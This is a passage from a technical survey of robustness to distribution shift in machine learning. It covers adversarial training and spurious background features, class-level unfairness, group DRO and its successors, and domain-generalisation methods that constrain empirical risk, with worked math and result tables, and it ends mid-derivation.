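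Recent work has mostly moved further from pixel perturbations. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), a paper on outlining objects in images, argues that models can easily filter out PGD noise and that it doesn't resemble real domain shifts. Its adversary instead alters each object's appearance by changing the mean and spread of its features within set limits. *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts* keeps a formal set of distributions but builds it around known transformations that preserve the label. The adversary chooses a transformation and then reweights the transformed data within a fixed limit, so the set can include large shifts without including every pixel perturbation of the same size.

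Xu and colleagues report an increase from 63.82% to 73.37% on VLCS with their learned style prompts after training on a single domain. The domains of VLCS differ mainly in background and viewpoint and have no style that can be named, so the gain suggests that a generator can produce useful variation without a label for it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) addresses the cow on the beach more directly by replacing the background itself. An earlier method of this kind needed masks or boxes marking the object in each training image.

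## Groups and spurious features

Adversarial training (AT) can change how much a model relies on the background of an image, even though it doesn't show the model birds in new places. Moayeri and colleagues argue that AT often increases a model's dependence on spurious features. This contradicts a common view that AT should reduce that dependence because it is what makes adversarial examples work. A background that fills most of the picture stays useful throughout AT because the adversary can't erase it.

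### A linear model with core and spurious features

Their argument starts from linear regression. The output is $Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$, where the features $X$ are normally distributed with mean zero, $W$ is normal noise, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ is zero on every spurious feature. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X,\theta\rangle$, and $\sigma^2$ is its expected squared error on clean data. Against an adversary who can change the features by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the expected loss has a closed form:

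$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle)^2\Big]=c_2\sigma^2+\big(c_1\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,$$

with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the attack norm, so that $1/p+1/q=1$. For an $\ell_2$ attack it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

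In the proof, the adversary always pushes the prediction further from $Y$, and Hölder's inequality limits the push to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so an error $e$ grows in size to $|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. Averaging the square of this requires the mean of $|e|$, which is $c_1\sigma$ for a normal error.

AT in this model is therefore ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, and the attack norm decides which weights count as large. Take one core feature $X_1$ and one spurious feature $X_2$, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. Let $Y=X_1$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$:

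| Weights on $(X_1,X_2)$ | Loss under $\ell_2$ attack | Loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Clean squared error | Clean squared error if the correlation drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $(0.55,\,0.45)$ | 0.304 | 0.480 | 0.051 | 0.415 |

Under the $\ell_2$ attack, the model that splits its weight between the core and spurious features has a lower loss than the model that uses only the core feature, although its clean error is five times as high. Its weight vector has length 0.71 instead of 1, so the adversary can shift its predictions less. When the correlation disappears, its clean error is more than forty times that of the core-only model.

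The split in the table is larger than the one AT would produce. The best weights against this $\ell_2$ adversary are about $(0.69,\,0.25)$, with a loss of 0.264, and their clean error without the correlation would be 0.169. But an $\ell_2$ adversary of any strength produces some reliance on $X_2$, because moving a small amount $t$ of weight from $X_1$ to $X_2$ shortens the weight vector by about $t$ and adds only $0.2t^2$ to the squared error, which lowers the loss for small enough $t$.

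The $\ell_\infty$ adversary gives no such benefit. It can change both features by the full $\varepsilon$ at once, so only the sum of the weights matters, and moving weight from one feature to the other leaves the sum unchanged. (Statisticians know the same contrast from ridge regression, which spreads weight over correlated features, and the lasso, which tends to pick one of them.)

This changes when the spurious feature has a larger scale. If $X_2$ has standard deviation 3, a weight of 0.15 on it affects predictions as much as a weight of 0.45 did before. The weights $(0.55,\,0.15)$ sum to only 0.70, and the loss under the $\ell_\infty$ attack is 0.299, lower than the core-only model's 0.340. In images, the background may well be the larger-scale feature, because changing it convincingly takes a larger perturbation than disguising the shape of a beak.

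Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They also compared an adversarially trained model that could use all five features with one that could use only the core features, then disturbed the correlations. The model with all five features was always more sensitive to the disturbance.

The theorem's authors point out two limits. It treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but a colour cast, for example, affects both the object and its background. It also describes the expected loss, so it does not cover what happens with a small training sample.

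### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

To test the idea on real images, Moayeri and colleagues took twenty ResNets that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They compared each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. Half of the twenty had been trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, with radii from 0.25 to 5, and half against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

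On ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, they measured how much accuracy falls when a picture's background comes from a random class instead of the picture's own class. Accuracy fell more than it did for the ordinary network in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. For the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ radius, it fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

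For Waterbirds, the gap is the difference in accuracy between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models had larger gaps than the ordinary networks. On both datasets, the gaps tended to widen as the training radius grew.

The $\ell_2$ result is consistent enough to take seriously, even though the ten models share two architectures and two baselines. The $\ell_\infty$ result is much weaker, since five or six out of ten is about what we would expect by chance. On a wider ResNet, some $\ell_\infty$ models had smaller gaps than the ordinary network. The linear model can explain why AT with an $\ell_\infty$ attack might leave reliance on the background unchanged, but not why AT would reduce that reliance.

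The Waterbirds test is also limited to what ERM does with features that came from AT on a different dataset. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network to keep it robust and trained only a new final layer on unperturbed Waterbirds images. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the whole network were trained adversarially on Waterbirds.

The wider gaps may also come from poorer bird features. The ResNet-50 trained at the largest $\ell_2$ radius had 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network. Its features may not distinguish a gull from a crow very well, and a final layer trained on data in which 95% of birds match their background would then rely more on the background. The effect on a waterbird on land would be the same, but the remedy would be better bird features rather than a different attack norm.

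Another test used ObjectNet, whose pictures differ from ImageNet's in background and viewpoint. AT models lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary models did. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions preserve the link between object and background, the share was roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that AT harms performance under distribution shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. ObjectNet can't isolate the effect of background, however, because viewpoint changes too. Models with low ImageNet accuracy may also lose a larger share of it on a hard test regardless of how they were trained, and the comparison included no ordinary models with equally low accuracy to rule this out.

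A more direct test adds noise to either the object or the background and compares the drops in accuracy. Relative sensitivity to the object fell as the $\ell_2$ radius grew, both on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, and on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. For $\ell_\infty$ models it fell only on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes in Salient ImageNet-1M, a small perturbation is enough to make a background fit some other class, so backgrounds there are "small" features in the sense of the linear model. They did not test this explanation separately.

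Conversely, they tested whether adding a spurious feature makes an ordinary network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that each tint usually matched one set of five classes, and trained without adversarial perturbations. A more reliable tint led to higher accuracy under attack on test images with the same tint pattern, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain in clean accuracy. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 of the pixel range, or about 64 brightness levels, and a typical attack is far too small to undo that change.

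### When $\ell_\infty$ perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, ask when this trade-off fails to appear. They study classification with labels $y=\pm1$, a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature is centred on $y\mu_1$, and the spurious feature is centred on $y\mu_2$ with probability $\zeta$ and on $-y\mu_2$ otherwise. The bias $\zeta$ is 0.5 when the spurious feature carries no information about the label and close to 1 when it nearly always agrees with the label. They measure how easy each feature is to classify by its separability, $m_i=\mu_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$, where $\Sigma_i$ is the feature's covariance. For a single feature with variance 1, this is $\mu_i^2$.

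In full AT the perturbations change whenever the model does, which makes the analysis hard. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with two stages:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the clean data.
2. Perturb every training example once against that classifier, and find the best linear classifier for the perturbed data.

They then compare the two classifiers on balanced test data, where the spurious feature does not help predict the label. Training with either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can lower accuracy when the bias is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one ($m_2>m_1$). But training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can raise accuracy when the bias is moderate, or when it is severe and the core feature is easier to separate.

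A simpler classifier shows where these conditions come from. Linear discriminant analysis weights each feature by the distance between its class means, divided by its variance within a class. On average the spurious feature is centred on $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2\,y$, because the examples that disagree with the label partly cancel the others. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves both features towards the wrong class by the same $\varepsilon$, which takes a larger share from whichever average is smaller. The classifier therefore shifts towards the core feature when

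$$(2\zeta-1)\,\mu_2<\mu_1.$$

Let $\mu_1=1$, $\mu_2=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The core average drops from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 10%. With $\zeta=0.7$, the spurious average drops from 0.6 to 0.5, a loss of 17%, so reliance on the spurious feature falls. With $\zeta=0.95$, it drops from 1.35 to 1.25, a loss of 7%, so reliance rises. An $\ell_2$ perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The same calculation then shows that the core feature always loses a larger share of its average than the spurious feature when $\zeta$ is between 0.5 and 1, which agrees with the result of Moayeri and colleagues for regression.

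The evidence for this refinement is entirely synthetic. Wang, Pan and Wang trained linear classifiers on two-dimensional data drawn from their own model, using both the two-stage scheme and standard AT. The results matched the theory. They don't test real images because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a bird is from its background. Their theoretical maps also use $\varepsilon=0.01$ with means between 0.5 and 3, so the effects on accuracy are necessarily small. Still, the analysis gives a plausible reason why the $\ell_\infty$ models in the Waterbirds test split six to four while the $\ell_2$ models all went in the same direction.

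### Uneven accuracy across classes

AT can also produce a disadvantaged part of the data where none was rare to begin with. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on it with ERM and with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and compared error rates by class:

| Class | ERM, clean error | AT, clean error | AT, error under attack |
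|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the ERM model misclassified every image in all four classes. AT reduced that error by 66 percentage points for cars and 17 for cats, and increased clean error by 4 points for cars and 24 for cats. Clean error rose most, and error under attack fell least, in the classes that were already hard to classify with ERM.

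The difference between the two classes is smaller in relative terms. AT roughly tripled the clean error for cats and more than tripled it for cars, so part of the widening gap could come from a rise in errors across all classes. To address this objection, Xu and colleagues built an example in which overall accuracy hardly changes. Two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs centred on $-\eta$ and $\eta$, and the second is $K$ times as spread out, which makes it harder to classify. An adversary moves every input by $\varepsilon$ towards the other class, so the best robust classifier is the one that would be optimal if the centres were at $\pm(\eta-\varepsilon)$. Xu and colleagues prove that its boundary lies closer to the harder class.

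With one input dimension, $\eta=2$, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, adversarial training (AT) moves the best boundary from $-0.34$ to $-0.08$. Clean error falls from 4.8% to 2.8% on the easier class and rises from 12.1% to 14.9% on the harder class. Average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, so AT can shift errors onto a harder class with little change in the total.

Xu and colleagues respond by constraining training so that no class's clean or attacked error exceeds the average by more than a set margin. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found uneven class accuracy across many datasets, architectures and training schedules, but reweighting the classes to even it out lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

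The unevenness has persisted in stronger models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) computed a certified robustness score for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the models, and cars were most often the strongest. The more robust models also had wider gaps between their best and worst classes. This doesn't prove that better defences treat classes less equally, because the gap is the difference between two scores and can widen just because all the scores rise.

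A class's accuracy is an average over its groups, so accuracy on the worst group is never higher than on the worst class. A model that recognises cats poorly may do even worse on cats in unusual places, but none of these three studies divided its classes into groups.

### Group DRO: an adversary that reweights

Group DRO trains directly against changes in the mix of groups, such as a test set with many more waterbirds on land. For groups $g=1,\dots,m$ with empirical risks $\hat R_g(\theta)$, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the risk on the worst group:

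$$\min_\theta\max_g\hat R_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_q\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\hat R_g(\theta).$$

The adversary chooses the proportions $q_g$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, but does not change the images. Its set of distributions is much wider than the $W_\infty$ ball behind AT in that it includes a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land, but much narrower in that, with four groups, the adversary has only three numbers to choose. Very few of its distributions are implausible. The approach requires naming the groups in advance and labelling every training example with its group.

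Training alternates between the adversary and the model:

1. Start with equal weights $q_g$.
2. Draw a group $g$ at random and an example from it, and compute the loss $L$.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q L}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model by gradient descent on the loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

The weights build up over time. With $\eta_q=0.1$ and losses that stay at 2.0 on one group and 0.2 on another, twenty updates on each make the first group's weight 37 times the second's. An earlier version switched abruptly to whichever group had the highest loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. For convex losses, they prove that after $T$ steps, the average of the models from training has a worst-group loss within a constant divided by $\sqrt T$ of the best possible. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for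 them this bound is only a guide. The method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, a far smaller increase than AT's.

### Why group DRO needed regularisation

A large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is near zero on every group, it is near zero on the worst group too, and the adversary has nothing left to reweight. ERM and group DRO then both count as solved, although the model may have memorised the rare images instead of learning what a waterbird looks like. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

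| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
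| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

Regularisation made ERM worse on the rare groups. A network that can't fit everything has to make mistakes somewhere, and ERM makes them where they cost the average least. Under group DRO, the same limit forces the network to give up some accuracy on the common groups. (The paper reports no worst-group gain from group DRO with standard settings, but on Waterbirds its own figures show one of 17 points.)

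Small groups still generalise less well than large ones. With the strong penalty, Waterbirds accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest group but by only 1.0 on the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, this term adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

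In a final comparison with a wider search over settings, they included a simpler rival that samples every group equally often. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task that Yi and colleagues also used, the spurious feature is the presence of negation words:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
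| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain on the two image datasets came from balancing the groups, which needs no adversary. On MultiNLI, balancing alone did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with a non-convex loss in which no fixed set of weights leads to the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

Group DRO's gains of 28 and 41 points on photographs are far larger than any that adversarial training has achieved on shifts other than noise and blur. But Group DRO has a large advantage, because it receives the group labels and is tested on the shift those labels describe.

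### Group DRO in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly tried to keep the gain while using fewer labels. The figures below come from *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). CivilComments is a collection of online comments, and the model has to recognise the toxic ones, whichever social groups they mention.

| Method | Group labels it uses | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
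| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| JTT | validation data, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| DFR | validation data, also to fit the final layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | validation data, also to fit the final layer | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

JTT trains a model twice, giving more weight the second time to the examples that the first model got wrong. XRM infers groups from the data and passes them to group DRO. DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps the features of an ERM model and refits only the final layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Its success suggests that ERM networks learn to recognise the birds, and that their errors come largely from how the final layer weighs bird against background. Refitting the final layer of Moayeri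 and colleagues' AT models on balanced data would show whether AT had damaged the bird features themselves, but they did not report this experiment.

Group DRO is still a strong baseline in this table, but the table copies published results obtained under different conditions, and such results vary widely. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, nearly 13 points below the original 91.4%. Their own method, which adds penalties on spurious directions in the network's features to a worst-group loss, reaches 91.2%, well above their figure for group DRO but not above the original one. Reported worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds also varies, from 51% to 75% across recent papers. This range is wider than the spread among the methods in the table that are meant to improve on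 ERM.

Delzer and Bender (2026) ran a harder test with much smaller groups in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They limited most of their datasets to 1,000 images, so that each rare group had eight images for training and two for validation. With two validation images, accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it nearly useless for choosing settings. They concluded that methods based on explaining a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images to fill out the rare groups. The ranking needs independent confirmation, because Bender had co-developed that method and the study applied group DRO to a model that was already biased instead of using it from the start. Automatic group labels, which avoid hand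 labelling, also became unreliable when the imbalance was severe.

Other researchers have brought group DRO closer to AT by giving the adversary more freedom within each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lets the adversary change the make-up of a minority group, and reports high worst-group accuracy on the original datasets too. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested the idea on census data with a shift in education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for a standard form of DRO without groups, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. The 3% result suggests that protecting against a general set of distributions may not help a particular group.

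Researchers have also used adversarial reweighting to train language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups questions by how often the model currently solves them. One version gives persistently hard groups more weight, and another gives them more attempts within the same computing budget. Compared with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, these versions raised the rate of finding a correct answer within eight attempts by up to 13.13% and 10.64%, respectively. Because the groups reflect difficulty and change during training, the result provides little evidence about spurious features.

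For someone who needs a guarantee for a rare group, how a classifier's confidence thresholds are set may matter more than how it was trained. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With one confidence threshold for all images, the sets from an ordinary model included the right label for 89% of test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of that gap without retraining. The choice of training method then changed worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points, compared with up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold.

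With a separate threshold for each group, the prediction sets include the right label at the chosen rate in every group, provided the calibration and test images within each group come from the same distribution. This guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and for any model, without a Wasserstein ball or a bound on the model class. But it requires group labels for the calibration data and knowledge of each test image's background, or a good guess at it. It is also weaker than a guarantee of accuracy, since a set containing both "waterbird" and "land bird" always includes the right label but is uninformative.

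## Keeping risk low on the training domains

A model's risk on a target domain $T$ equals its risk on the training domains $S$ plus the difference between the two:

$$R_T(\theta)=R_S(\theta)+\big[R_T(\theta)-R_S(\theta)\big].$$

Most methods for domain generalisation try to shrink the bracket, usually called the generalisation gap. A method can shrink this gap and still do worse on the target if it raises the first term by more. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, suggest that this explains why so many methods do worse than ERM. Adversarial training (AT) usually raises the first term too, which explains its losses on new domains in the same way.

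### A smaller gap and a worse result

Their main evidence comes from CORAL, which penalises differences between training domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. Py150, a dataset in *WILDS*, tests Python code completion. ERM predicted 75.4% of method and class names correctly in the repositories it had trained on and 67.9% in new ones. CORAL had a smaller gap (4.7 points against 7.5) but was less accurate on both kinds of repository, at 70.6% and 65.9%. Across nine datasets, CORAL had the smaller gap on seven, but ERM also had the better target score on seven.

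For two of the nine datasets, the scores that Sener and Koltun list for the training domains are validation scores. One of the two contains molecules, and those used for validation have structures that don't occur in training. Without these two datasets, CORAL has the smaller gap on five of the remaining seven and ERM has the better target score on six, so the argument still holds. On the molecules, CORAL reached an average precision of 20.0% on its own training data, compared with 36.1% for ERM, which is the clearest case of a penalty hindering learning.

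The gap also depends on how hard the target domain is. In *WILDS*, a network trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America. When images from the target fields replaced part of the training set, the score on the remaining target images was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the original network. Nearly half of the 26-point gap therefore comes from the target images being harder. This difficulty matters less when comparing two methods on the same pair of domains.

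### Where adversarial training loses accuracy

Alhamoud and colleagues report clean accuracy on both the training domains and the target, so the same split is possible for AT. These are the points that their mixed loss with PGD lost relative to ERM:

| Dataset | Loss on the target | Loss on the training domains | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4.95 | 1.86 | 3.09 |
| OfficeHome | 6.69 | 5.04 | 1.65 |
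| VLCS | 5.40 | 4.64 | 0.76 |
| TerraIncognita | 16.57 | 15.10 | 1.47 |

CORAL and AT both lost accuracy on the training domains, but CORAL reduced the gap, while AT increased it on all four datasets. On PACS, most of AT's lost accuracy came from the gap, which rose from 14.45 to 17.54 points. On the other three datasets, 75% to 91% of the loss was already present on the training domains, and the increases in the gap on VLCS and TerraIncognita are within the noise of four runs.

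But subtracting accuracies can understate how much worse a model transfers. On TerraIncognita, ERM kept 51% of its training-location accuracy at a new camera location, while the mixed loss kept only 38%. If the mixed loss had also kept 51%, its accuracy at the new location would have been 7.7 points below ERM's instead of 16.6. By that measure, worse transfer accounts for more than half of the gap.

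TRADES behaved like CORAL on one dataset, VLCS. It reduced the gap between training-domain and target accuracy from 9.79 to 9.22 points, but training-domain accuracy fell by 5.76 points, so target accuracy fell by 5.19 points.

### Minimising the penalty among the best fits

The usual recipe minimises the sum of the empirical risk and a penalty. Sener and Koltun minimise the penalty only among the models that already have the lowest empirical risk:

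$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\hat R(\theta').$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with empirical risk $(\theta_1-1)^2$ and penalty $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$. Minimising the sum gives $\theta_1=0.5$ and $\theta_2=0$, with an empirical risk of 0.25. The constrained version gives $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, with an empirical risk of zero. The penalty still determines $\theta_2$, which has no effect on the empirical risk. A large network has many such degrees of freedom, because many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well.

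Nobody can guarantee that gradient descent finds the global minimum for a deep network. Sener and Koltun therefore settle for a stationary point, where the gradient of the empirical risk is zero. At step $t$ the weights change by $-\eta G^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the update $G^t$ may differ from the true gradient in order to lower the penalty. The expected update must stay within $D/\sqrt t$ of the gradient, for some constant $D$. Suppose also that the slope of $\hat R$ is at most $L$, its curvature at most $\mu$, its size at most $\Delta$, and the mean squared length of an update at most $V$. With a suitable learning rate,

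$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\hat R(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2\big(\sqrt{\Delta\mu V}+LD\big)}{\sqrt T}.$$

The proof sums the decrease in expected risk over all steps. Each step lowers the expected risk by at least $\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat R\|^2 - \mu\eta^2V/2 - \eta LD/\sqrt t$, where the second term accounts for curvature and the third for the deviation. The total decrease can't exceed the range of the risk, which limits the sum of the expected squared gradient norms. The deviations sum to at most $2D\sqrt T$, so dividing by $T$ leaves a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

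To choose the updates, they adapt an algorithm from rate–distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a signal for a given loss of fidelity. The penalty takes the place of the compressed size, and the distance from the true gradient takes the place of the lost fidelity. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on every training domain in the batch, and the gradient of the penalty.
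2. For each weight in the network, add up the positive gradients from the domains to form one candidate update, and the negative ones to form another.
3. Give each candidate a probability of one half.
4. For each domain, multiply a candidate's probability by $e^{-(\text{penalty}+\beta\,\text{distance})/\gamma}$, where the distance is to that domain's own gradient, and rescale so that the two probabilities sum to 1. Average over the domains, and repeat 25 times.
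5. Draw one candidate with the resulting probabilities and apply it.

The weight $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt t$, so the penalty influences the updates more at the start of training and the empirical risk more at the end.

The theorem doesn't fully cover this procedure, because no step checks the limit of $D/\sqrt t$. If one domain contributes a gradient of $+3$ and another $-1$, the true gradient is $+2$, but the candidates are $+3$ and $-1$. Their average equals the true gradient only if $+3$ has a probability of exactly 3/4, which the procedure doesn't enforce.

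Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees very little about accuracy. A stationary point can be a bad model, such as the network with all its weights at zero. The theorem applies only to the training sample, not to new images from the same domains, and it does not bound the risk in the target domain.

### Results on WILDS and DomainBed

The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. The table gives each method's score on the training domains, then on the target. Scores are percentages, except on PovertyMap, where they are correlations.

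| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | CORAL with the new solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 47.0 → 31.0 | 43.5 → 32.8 | 48.1 → 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 93.2 → 70.3 | 95.4 → 59.5 | 95.5 → 75.2 |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | 58.3 → 32.8 | 55.0 → 31.0 | 56.0 → 33.9 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 57.3 → 53.8 | 55.1 → 52.9 | 56.6 → 53.7 |
| Py150 (Python code) | 75.4 → 67.9 | 70.6 → 65.9 | 75.4 → 68.3 |
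| PovertyMap (wealth from satellites) | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.60 → 0.49 |

On the molecule dataset, the target scores were 27.2 for ERM, 17.9 for CORAL and 25.8 for CORAL with the solver. The solver improved CORAL on all seven datasets. Sener and Koltun write that the combination beats ERM on six, but by their own figures it does so on five, because it is also 0.1 points behind on Amazon.

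The improvement is real, but the proposed explanation fits only some of the datasets. On Py150, CORAL's score rose by 4.8 points on the training domains and 2.4 on the target, as expected if the solver had removed excess risk. On Camelyon17, the target score rose by almost 16 points while the training score hardly moved (95.4 to 95.5), so the gain came from a smaller gap between the two. Scores on this dataset also vary a lot between runs. On FMoW and PovertyMap, the target score also rose more than the training score.

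On DomainBed, the solver raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 67.5% to 68.2% for CORAL, from 67.1% to 68.1% for FISH (which aligns the domains' gradients) and from 65.6% to 67.7% for VREx (which penalises differences in risk between domains). ERM averaged 66.6%. More than half of the gain for VREx came from DomainNet, where VREx without the solver had done unusually badly.

Because the solver needs a separate gradient for every domain in a batch, one pass through Camelyon17 took 72 minutes instead of 19. Sener and Koltun gave every method the same total running time, so theirs made fewer passes through the data.

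### When the domains conflict

Sener and Koltun acknowledge that the constraint doesn't help when the training domains contain a strong spurious feature. A model that ignores the feature can't reach the lowest empirical risk, so the constraint excludes the model that would do best on the target domain.

On Colored MNIST, keeping the training error low can greatly increase the target error. With the reversed domain as the target, a classifier that uses only colour errs on 15% of the training digits and 90% of the target digits, while one that uses only shape errs on 25% of both. The solver made little difference on this dataset, where its three versions averaged 51.9% to 52.7%, compared with 51.5% for ERM.

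They consider the exception irrelevant to their benchmarks because they think one model could do well on all the domains at once. That is plausible for tissue images from several hospitals, but less so for camera-trap photos, where the scenery at the training locations can help predict the animal.

### Why adversarial training raises clean error

AT has no explicit domain penalty, but it still raises error on clean images from the training domains. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, doubt that the cause on CIFAR-10 is a conflict between accuracy and robustness, as in Zhang and colleagues' example where no classifier can have both, or a network too small to achieve both. Perturbations too small for a person to notice don't change what a picture shows, so an accurate and robust classifier should exist. The network was also large enough,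 since after AT it classified 100% of the training images correctly, both clean and attacked. Its clean accuracy fell only on test images, by about eight points.

They conclude that AT needs more data to generalise as well as ordinary training, and they built a small regression problem to show how this can happen. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. The correct function is therefore a staircase, but a straight line through the whole numbers is almost as good. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds the line. AT must also give the right output slightly to either side of each example, so it fits a flat step there. This requires a more complicated curve, which AT fits badly between the examples. With 25,000 examples, AT learns the whole staircase and has a lower error than ordinary training. The loss is convex, so a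 failure of optimisation can't explain the difference.

If the correct function is flat, adversarial training (AT) helps at every sample size, because requiring the same output for nearby inputs averages out noise. AT lowered clean error on MNIST, most of all with few training examples. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean error, but by less as the training set grew.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, a follow-up by the same group, shows that even correctly labelled extra examples can do harm. The output is a weighted sum of three features, with true weights $(1,0,\theta_3)$, and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$. Of all the weights that fit the data, the learner picks the shortest vector, so it sets the first two to zero. Now add the example $(1,1,0)$, whose correct output is 1. The shortest fit becomes $(0.5,0.5,\theta_3)$. The error on the first weight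 has halved, but the second weight, which was exactly right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error changes from

$$\lambda_1\quad\text{to}\quad\tfrac14(\lambda_1+\lambda_2),$$

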